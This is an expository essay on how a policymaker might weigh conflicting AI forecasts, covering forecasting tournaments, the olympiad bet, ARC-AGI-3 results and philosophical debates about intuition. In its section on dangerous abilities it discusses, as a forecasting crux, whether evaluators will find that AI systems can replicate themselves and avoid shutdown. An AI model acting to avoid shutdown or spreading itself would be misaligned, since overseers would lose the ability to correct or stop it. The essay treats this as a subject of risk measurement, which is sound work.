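Opponents who work together also commonly change their views only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

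Better questions might have separated the rival views more clearly. Participants spent about ten minutes on most forecasts, and there were so few participants that many of the rankings could be due to chance. Participants also struggled with some of the wording. One complained that a forecast about AI systems pursuing self-preservation as a step towards other goals depended entirely on who was judging. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found several definitions confusing and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others.

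The search for common ground may have produced weaker questions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that tests on which every theory makes a prediction can be far from what the theories are mainly about. The AI participants were free to choose their own cruxes, but a question that both sides could forecast by 2030 might similarly miss what each side cares about most. People could find more informative questions for themselves than for both sides at once. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each individual, it was worth 5.3% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 9.5% to the median sceptic.

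Another explanation is that the two views make similar predictions until late in the century. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

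The longer period accounts for only part of that agreement. For harm of this broader kind before 2100, the groups already said 7.6% and 35%, a ratio of about 5, compared with a ratio of well over 100 for existential catastrophe. Much of the narrowing came from widening the definition. The groups also disagreed about the near future, with the concerned group 25 times as likely as the sceptics to expect evaluators to find the dangerous abilities. (Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

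A difference in how the two sides interpret evidence explains more of the pattern. The median concerned participant will still put the risk at 22.8% if evaluators find nothing by 2030, and the median sceptic will still put it at only 1% if they find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them together, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, because they agreed about what a boom would mean and so could settle almost everything by waiting. The participants could not, because they disagreed about what the events would mean as well as about whether they would happen.

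Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to broader beliefs. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and thought survival would require many things to go right. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

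It is less clear that these are general habits of mind. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If not, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another commenter thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence points the other way. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against this argument. That reply assumes that good records on short-run questions carry over to this question, which nobody has shown. A similar exercise with both groups on an unrelated subject would help answer the first commenter. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a possible next study.

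The official can check whether A and B have the same problem before she pays for a trial. B would put fully automated AI research at only 7.5% after a success, so she should ask what B could see by 2028 that would raise the figure to 50%. B might name a company running a whole research division without people for three months. If A agrees that this would be decisive, and that its absence would count heavily against the 2036 claim, the official has a much better crux than the trial. If B can't name anything, B's estimate will stay low whatever happens by 2028, so she shouldn't treat the fact that it stayed low as evidence that B is right.

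## What have the near-term tests shown so far?

Some older forecasts about AI can already be checked, so the official can see how such tests turn out without waiting for her own trial. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 exercise in which experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another about extinction from AI. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

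### How the tournament's forecasters did

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even on questions in the experts' own fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

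Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The table shows the chance each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Of the benchmarks, MATH tests competition mathematics and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
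| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level olympiad performance in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but the same general progress in language models contributed to all four. If the results were correlated at 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.6 independent results under the formula used earlier for experts with shared errors, and the combined ratio would be about 5.

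The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general expectation of rapid change, as well as to knowledge of AI. The official faces the reference class problem again and has to decide whether the relevant record is the AI questions or the whole set.

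Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

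This gives the official a reason to prefer a group's median forecast to any one member's. It is less useful to B, who might cite the no-change rule's success as support, because a rule can do well when little changes without being able to predict when something will change.

### Why accuracy did not settle the argument about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were neither the least nor the most worried about AI, so their accuracy gives the official no reason to favour either B's kind of scepticism or the other side.

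Track records can help someone choose between long-run views only if people with better records tend to favour one of them. Here they did not, so the participants' scores would not help the official decide which side was right. Neither side can dismiss the other as bad forecasters, either.

Skill may still be related to beliefs about AI risk despite this result, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If the true correlation were 0.3 but luck accounted for three quarters of the variance in people's scores, the observed correlation would shrink to 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. In a sample of 169 people with no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in 20, so researchers could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3.

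The participants' short-run forecasts may also have been too similar to test their long-run views. Karger and colleagues found that people who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for the next three years, so the pattern fits both explanations.

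*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers might one day have conscious experiences, also found little relationship between how well participants predicted other participants' answers and most of their beliefs about digital minds. More accurate participants did expect large populations of digital minds to grow faster. This is weak evidence, since each score came from only two questions and may have measured how well people guessed who else was taking the survey.

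### The bet on an olympiad gold medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In late 2021 they looked for a nearer event they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

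They also had to agree on a deadline. Both had at some point talked about the end of 2025. Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that his 8% probability was for a system built before the contest. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

The likelihood ratio is 16 / 8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If the bet were a fair test of everything the two men disagreed about, someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds probability of being right. If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have given Christiano only a 52% probability of being right.

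But Christiano wrote beforehand that the bet was mostly a test of "a particular intuition I have about a field I haven't ever worked in". He thought it had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He also thought it had little bearing on whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the forecasts came from the two men's wider views, and that otherwise both views would have implied a 12% chance of gold. Yudkowsky's view then implies 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 12 = 12.8%, and Christiano's implies 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.2%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, so the gold result raises trust in Yudkowsky's wider view only from 50% to 53%. Reaching 95% would take 23 independent results with a ratio of 1.14, compared with five with a ratio of 2.

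Readers raised the same objection at the time. One thought a win should multiply Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05. Christiano had first written that a win should double it, but he moved that sentence to a footnote and agreed it would be reasonable not to change much either way.

The gold medal mattered more for Christiano's forecasts. He had written that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Given his 8% probability of a gold medal, to be consistent he should also have planned to lower the 25% to about 23.7% if no AI won gold, since 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 = 25.

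The same result gives larger ratios between some other forecasters. Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, although the forecasts date from different months and the exact questions may have differed. One reader of Christiano's post had said 30% and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. That forecast has a ratio of almost 4 to Christiano's, but it is only one success, and nobody has counted the reader's other intuitions.

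How much credit a forecast deserves also depends on when it was made. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. Predicting gold in the summer of 2025 therefore deserved much less credit than predicting it in 2021.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test. They wanted an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky would also take a risk, but they could not find a clear-cut one that would resolve in time. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but that could take until then to resolve. When the olympiad result came in, one reader admitted losing track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

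### ARC-AGI and the sceptics

Some people feel that AI systems only recombine what they have seen in training and will fail at anything really new. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this intuition with unfamiliar problems that ordinary people can solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that the best entry scored 24%.

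*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding next version, made up of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

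Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with this software, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

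The organisers had themselves predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. They now say this holds for brute-force methods but not for the leading models. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The results refute the claim that today's AI systems cannot learn small, unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do.

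The tests do not refute every doubt about AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent how complex and open-ended the real world is. ARC Prize is considering how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Both are much closer to A's claim about 2036. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

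Someone could suspect the sceptics of moving the goalposts, which they would be doing if they decided only after a bad result that the test never mattered. Someone who revises a belief fairly gives up the part that failed, keeps only what the test did not cover, and says what would count against the rest. It also helps if they stated the test's limits beforehand. ARC Prize meets most of these standards. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it has admitted that its prediction about efficiency was wrong. But it has not yet published its next test, so there is no definite result that would count against its remaining doubt.

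Scoring disputes need rules that apply to everyone. When OpenAI contested the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, ruled out software built specifically for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that ARC Prize's own score had disadvantaged OpenAI. A sceptic who accepts such a rule can't later reject a high score just because a general setting helped the model remember.

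The official should also expect low scores on any new benchmark of this kind. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't, so a score near zero at release mostly reflects how they chose the tasks. How long the score stays low is better evidence. The score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in about four months.

### Forecasts about 2025

Forecasts on the optimistic side have had mixed results too. *AI 2027*, the scenario whose timelines model titotal criticised, contained many predictions about 2025, which its authors graded early the next year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and rates most of the qualitative ones as on pace.

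The measurable predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters' estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because they now think they set the starting point too high. They explained to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that METR had not yet published its trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, when they wrote the scenario.

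The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less informative about progress. The grade also depends on which forecast is compared with METR's time horizons. These grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn curve the group had published.

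Many of the qualitative predictions were easier to satisfy. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* marks a passage about how companies train models as correct but notes that it was already true when it was written. *AI 2027* imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the grading post estimates the lead at two months at most. In the LessWrong comments on that post, one reader objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

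If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they place the rise between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is a sensible way to revise a forecast, but it assumes the scenario got the sequence of events right and only the speed wrong. The first year is a much better test of the speed than of whether superintelligence follows automated coding.

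Bolder forecasts failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. It also lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and marks it mostly false.

A survey of 421 people gives a fairer picture of ordinary forecasts because everyone answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results at the end of the year.

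| Measure | Latest figure when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
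| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on several benchmarks, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure, forecasters who expected revenue to grow as much as threefold would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

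People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 made slightly less accurate near-term forecasts than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of scepticism, because 90% of participants expected such AI by 2040. Epoch AI also points out that two people can agree about benchmark scores and still have very different timelines if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

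These results don't support a standard correction to every AI forecast. Participants in the tournament were too cautious about AI in 2022, those in the survey were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted too much. The official could add a little to a superforecaster's estimate of AI progress, but the same correction would make A's forecast more extreme without any evidence that A is too cautious.

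### The crux about dangerous abilities

The adversarial collaboration's best crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Some recent evidence makes such a finding more likely. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from model autonomy, a category that covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, from low to medium. The survey's median forecaster had given this a 65% chance. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and plan in it without instructions, which an AI system acting alone would need to do.

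None of this answers the collaboration's question, which requires an independent finding. A company's rating of its own models is not independent, and a model can be good at games without being able to maintain itself on other people's computers. The question stays open until the end of 2030, unless an evaluator reports before then that a model has the required abilities.

Even strong evidence on this crux would barely change the two sides' forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose that everything seen so far is four times as likely in a world where evaluators find the abilities by 2030 as in one where they don't. If we treat each group's median answers as one person's, the concerned group's probability that evaluators will find the abilities by then would rise from 25% to 57%, and the sceptics' from 1% to about 4%. Based on their earlier answers, the concerned group's forecast of catastrophe would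 then rise from 23.4% to 24.1%, and the sceptics' from 0.11% to 0.13%.

### When short-run success supports a long-run view

Suppose A forecasts much better than B over the next two years. This supports A's 90% only if the near-term forecasts follow from A's reasons for that figure and B's reasons imply something different. A should also do better than a trend line, since anyone can continue a trend. There must also be enough independent results to make luck an unlikely explanation.

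A's success on near-term tests is evidence about 2036 only if whatever made A right also matters for 2036. A might predict test scores well by following the growth of computing power, but fully automated research also depends on whether companies choose to stop involving people. In the 2025 survey, the same people forecast benchmarks well and revenue badly, so their skill did not fully carry over from one kind of AI question to another, even though both forecasts were for the same year.

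The table shows how much this matters. The official starts out trusting A's and B's reasoning about 2036 equally, at 50% each. If the near-term record is relevant to 2036, she updates by its full likelihood ratio, and if it isn't, she stays at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio of the near-term record, in A's favour | 20% chance that it is relevant to 2036 | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 67% | 77% |
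| 50 | 60% | 74% | 88% |

If there is a 20% chance that the record is relevant, making it ten times as strong raises her trust in A by only 3 points. Increasing that chance to 80% raises her trust by 20 points, even with the weaker record. She should therefore focus less on collecting more benchmark forecasts from A and B than on questions that resemble the 2036 claim, such as whether companies already let AI systems choose research projects without approval.

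Researchers can also measure how well accuracy carries over to longer horizons. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, calls for tournaments that keep scoring short-term accuracy while testing new ways to advance long-term debates. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then plans to check whether people who did well after three years also did well after eight, and whether the best of them hold different views about existential risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The 2030 results will arrive six years before A's claim can be checked, but too late for the official's decision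 this year.

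## If every unvalidated intuition is discounted, what is left to judge with?

The official has found reasons to give A's 90% and B's 1% less weight than A and B do, but nobody has validated her judgments either. She decided which past technologies resemble AI and guessed how often people like A raise false alarms. A could fairly ask why her intuitions should count for more than A's.

A could make this complaint in four ways. First, choosing a reference class, a cue or a premise takes intuition, so the methods for checking A's intuition depend on someone else's. Second, the rule "discount what is unvalidated" may itself be unvalidated. Third, if the official applies the rule to everything, she has no basis for acting. Fourth, a discounted estimate has to move towards something, so the rule favours whatever view she treats as the default.

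Philosophers have argued about similar complaints for decades, though usually about a different kind of intuition. Suppose a traveller drives past a field with thousands of white poodles that look like sheep from the road. She believes there is a sheep in the field, and by luck there is one, hidden among the poodles. Many philosophers find it obvious that she doesn't know this, even though her belief is true and justified. They treat that reaction as evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* distinguishes such reactions from the hunches of experienced nurses and firefighters, so arguments about one kind don't automatically apply to the other.

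### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that nobody can check philosophical intuitions the way scientists check their instruments. When Galileo's critics suspected that the telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the Moon, the proper reply was to point it at something of known size and shape. To check an intuition about knowledge, a philosopher would need another way to find the right answers, probably a complete theory of knowledge. But anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuition. Cummins concluded that philosophers should put no faith in intuitions they cannot calibrate.

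A's forecast has a similar timing problem. People will be able to check it at the end of 2036, when the official will no longer need it.

Cummins's standard is too strict. Irikefe points out in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that eyesight would fail it. An ophthalmologist uses her own eyes to test a patient's, and any colleague who tested hers also relied on eyesight, so at some point someone relied on eyes that nobody had tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets two conditions for any argument against intuition. It must not count equally against perception and memory, and its premises must not rest on the kind of intuition it rejects. Requiring people to validate every source before trusting it fails both conditions.

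In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a more realistic check called extrapolative calibration. It requires known answers for some cases, and an explanation of how the instrument works that gives a reason to trust it on the rest. Galileo's telescope needed this kind of check. As Irikefe notes, quoting the philosopher Edouard Machery, people could test the telescope on towers but not on lunar mountains, and opponents argued that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky.

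A's predictions about next year's research tasks can be checked soon, like the telescope's view of the towers, but those about 2036 cannot, like its view of the Moon. Even if A predicts next year's tasks well, the official needs an explanation of why the same skill would work ten years ahead. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, stable cues and practice with quick feedback, partly explain when intuition is reliable, but they give her little reason to think A's skill extends that far.

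Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers could yet carry out such a check. Irikefe is more hopeful about cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, because people judge them with their everyday abilities. Such cases can still be improbable, as winning a lottery is, even though it requires only that a few balls fall differently. He is much less hopeful about cases that would need different laws of nature, and he leaves it to experiments to settle the question. Forecasts about AI probably differ in the same way. A failed training run involves familiar events, while AI systems taking over a whole field of research may involve events that nobody has the experience to judge.

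### Does rejecting intuition undermine itself?

In *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, a 1992 exchange with P. F. Strawson, George Bealer argues against the view that only experience and observation count as basic evidence. He argues that people who hold this view still use intuition to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a simple explanation. If those intuitions are unreliable, so is everything built on them, because the errors affect what counts as a check. If they are reliable, then our intuition that intuitions are evidence should be reliable too, and the view is false.

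*Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2020) replies that this begs the question against Bealer's main opponent, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, by assuming that justification must rest on foundations. Even if Bealer is right, his argument does little to help A. He distinguishes intuitions from guesses and hunches, such as a feeling that a coin is in someone's left hand. He also excludes the physical intuition that a house will fall if somebody digs away the ground beneath it, because the house could conceivably stay up. A's 90% concerns something that may or may not happen, so Bealer's argument does not cover it. The argument does apply to the official's sense of what counts as evidence.

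Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, defends a principle that could also cover A's impression. If something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. He argues that anyone who denies this defeats their own position, because they too have to rely on how things seem. Critics reply that perhaps only some appearances justify belief, which would avoid the problem.

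Huemer's principle leaves plenty of room for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* describes two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt an appearance. A stick looks bent in water but feels straight, which is evidence that it is not bent. An object looks red but is under a red light, so its look is no longer a good guide to its colour. The official has both kinds of reason to doubt A. The base rate and B's report are evidence against A's claim, and the poor feedback on long-range forecasts makes A's feeling of certainty a weak guide. A may have been justified in believing the claim before learning any of this, but now has to answer these reasons for doubt.

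A cannot answer the challenge just by pointing out that the official uses intuition too. Silva (2015) explains why in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*. Suppose somebody has good reason to think that intuition is unreliable and that unreliable sources justify nothing. If the second claim rests on intuition, the argument against intuition undermines itself. But intuition's defenders still aren't entitled to trust it until they deal with the evidence that it is unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that a reason to think a source unreliable counts against every belief based on it. A therefore cannot use their own confidence to show that they are reliable.

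Weinberg suggested in 2007 how someone might distrust intuition without becoming a general sceptic. Every source is sometimes wrong, so he proposed judging sources by how well people can detect and correct their errors. People can check a doubtful sight by moving closer, touching the object or asking someone else. He thought philosophers had no comparable way to catch their intuitive errors and should therefore stop relying on those intuitions. Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, found significant objections to his account. She concluded that nobody had yet shown a problem specific to philosophical intuition rather than a wider one.

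Weinberg's question is still useful for forecasts, because people can find some errors before the outcome is known. When A's answers about the parts of the question multiplied to 63%, A had to explain the gap between that and 90%. After the code for the *AI 2027* timelines model was published, titotal found faults in the model within months. Neither check shows that the corrected forecast is right, but an intuition that has been through such checks deserves more weight than an equally confident one whose holder offers nothing to check.

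### The four complaints applied to A

Choosing a reference class does take intuition. If the official chooses it openly, A can challenge a short list of cases instead of a general feeling that AI is overhyped, and can see how much the answer depends on the choice. But choosing openly doesn't establish which class is correct. The complaint is right on this point, and the official's range of estimates should reflect that uncertainty.

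The rule about discounting has better support than the complaint suggests. The studies in which formulas matched or beat experts and the studies that found people's estimated ranges too narrow both used real outcomes. These results support giving less weight to confident judgments in fields with poor feedback, but not ignoring every unchecked judgment. For example, a hospital that had ignored its nurses' hunches would have missed infections.

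Most of those results come from other fields, so applying them to AI takes a further judgment. The evidence from AI itself is mixed. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were already too doubtful about AI winning an olympiad gold, so moving their forecasts closer to "nothing changes" would have made the forecasts less accurate.

If the official removed every unvalidated judgment, she would have nothing left to judge with. She could not rule out any probability between 0% and 100%, and new evidence would not narrow that range. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds at every point in the range, but the range already includes arbitrarily small and arbitrarily large odds, so it stays just as wide. She has to use judgment to rule out some probabilities before she can learn anything from evidence.

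Reducing A's weight does not have this result. Even when she seriously doubted that A's reports meant anything, hearing "90%" still raised her estimate.

The complaint about defaults is the hardest to answer. If she starts at 12%, A's report alone moves her to 29%, which cuts A's stated odds by a factor of 22. B's report alone, if she treats it as equally informative, moves her to about 4%, which raises B's stated odds by a factor of only 4.5. If she had started at 50%, the same procedure would have cut A's odds by a factor of 3 and raised B's by a factor of 33. Both calculations treat A and B as equally reliable, so the difference comes only from her starting point.

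She therefore has to defend the 12% as carefully as she questions A. The seventy years without fully automated AI research are a reason to start below 50%, but they also suggest that 12% might be too high.

A default about how to act needs a separate defence, because waiting for proof favours one side. An official who spends nothing until A proves the claim has sided with B in practice, and one who bans a technology until B proves it safe has sided with A. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions concerns what governments owe people, so the forecasting evidence cannot settle it.

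### When modesty becomes a habit

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes habitual modesty, the practice of distrusting your own reasoning and deferring to experts or averages because many people who feel equally sure are wrong. For example, he had agreed with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, where a modest person would have asked how he could know better than a central bank. The bank later loosened its policy, and he thinks the results showed that the critics were right. He argues that the bank's decision-makers had little personal incentive to get the policy right, so their choice was weak evidence that it was correct.

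Yudkowsky prefers to ask whether the people in a particular field have the knowledge and incentives to get an answer right, and he encourages readers to bet on questions whose answers they will learn. This is good advice for the official, who should look for specific reasons to doubt A and drop any discount she can't explain. But a few successes that he chose himself can't show how often people are right when they overrule experts. He was also partly deferring to experts in his example, since he had chosen which economists to believe.

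Modesty can also let an ordinary feeling overrule an argument that nobody has answered. Joe Carlsmith describes this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had taken the arguments for danger from AI seriously for years, but the danger had never quite felt real to him. It felt more real once he saw more capable systems, even though he had expected them. He argues that people who can foresee becoming more worried when advanced AI arrives should be more worried already.

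Suppose the official's intuition is that the chance of fully automated AI research by 2036 is 2%. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will be doing half of one company's research by 2030, and knows that if this happened she would raise her estimate to 50%. That scenario alone adds 15 percentage points (0.3 × 50%) to the average of her expected later estimates, which is therefore well above 2%. To be consistent, she has to lower the 30%, lower the 50% or raise the 2%.

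She can't tell from the calculation which of the three numbers to change. Her gut may be reacting to a real flaw in the argument that she hasn't yet put into words. She should look for that flaw, perhaps by asking which step feels wrong, before she lets the feeling override the other two numbers.

### Stating a range

A single number can hide how little the official knows. She could instead use an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities, often a range, that the evidence does not let her choose between. She could start from Davidson's plausible results of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036. She might not know whether the two reports together favour A by a ratio of 3, favour B by the same ratio, or fall somewhere in between. Her range would then run from about 0.3% (1% adjusted by the ratio favouring B) to about 40% (18% adjusted by the ratio favouring A).

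B's 1% is inside this range and A's 90% is outside it. That doesn't prove A wrong, because she chose the ends of the range by judgment. The ends are easier to defend than any single figure between them, but she should expect to move them if A shows her evidence not reflected in a reference class.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers ask for a different pair of numbers, one for how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and one for how strong the evidence against it is. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He thinks ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI.

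Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Belief measures the evidence for a star, which is 1/6 because you know of one star among six sides. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against a star. You know that two sides are blank, so it is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

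Lohn splits an expert's view into three shares that add up to 1: evidence for the event, evidence against it and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for the event by the sum of the evidence for and against it. A 25% chance of catastrophe could therefore come from one expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from another with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second has almost no evidence either way.

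Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, whose two sides started with probabilities of catastrophe about 250 times apart. Both sides could have given belief in catastrophe the same share, 0.0005. If the sceptics gave 0.4995 to disbelief and 0.5 to ignorance, their probability would be 0.1%. If the concerned group gave 0.0015 to disbelief and 0.998 to ignorance, theirs would be 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these shares, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their written reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too.

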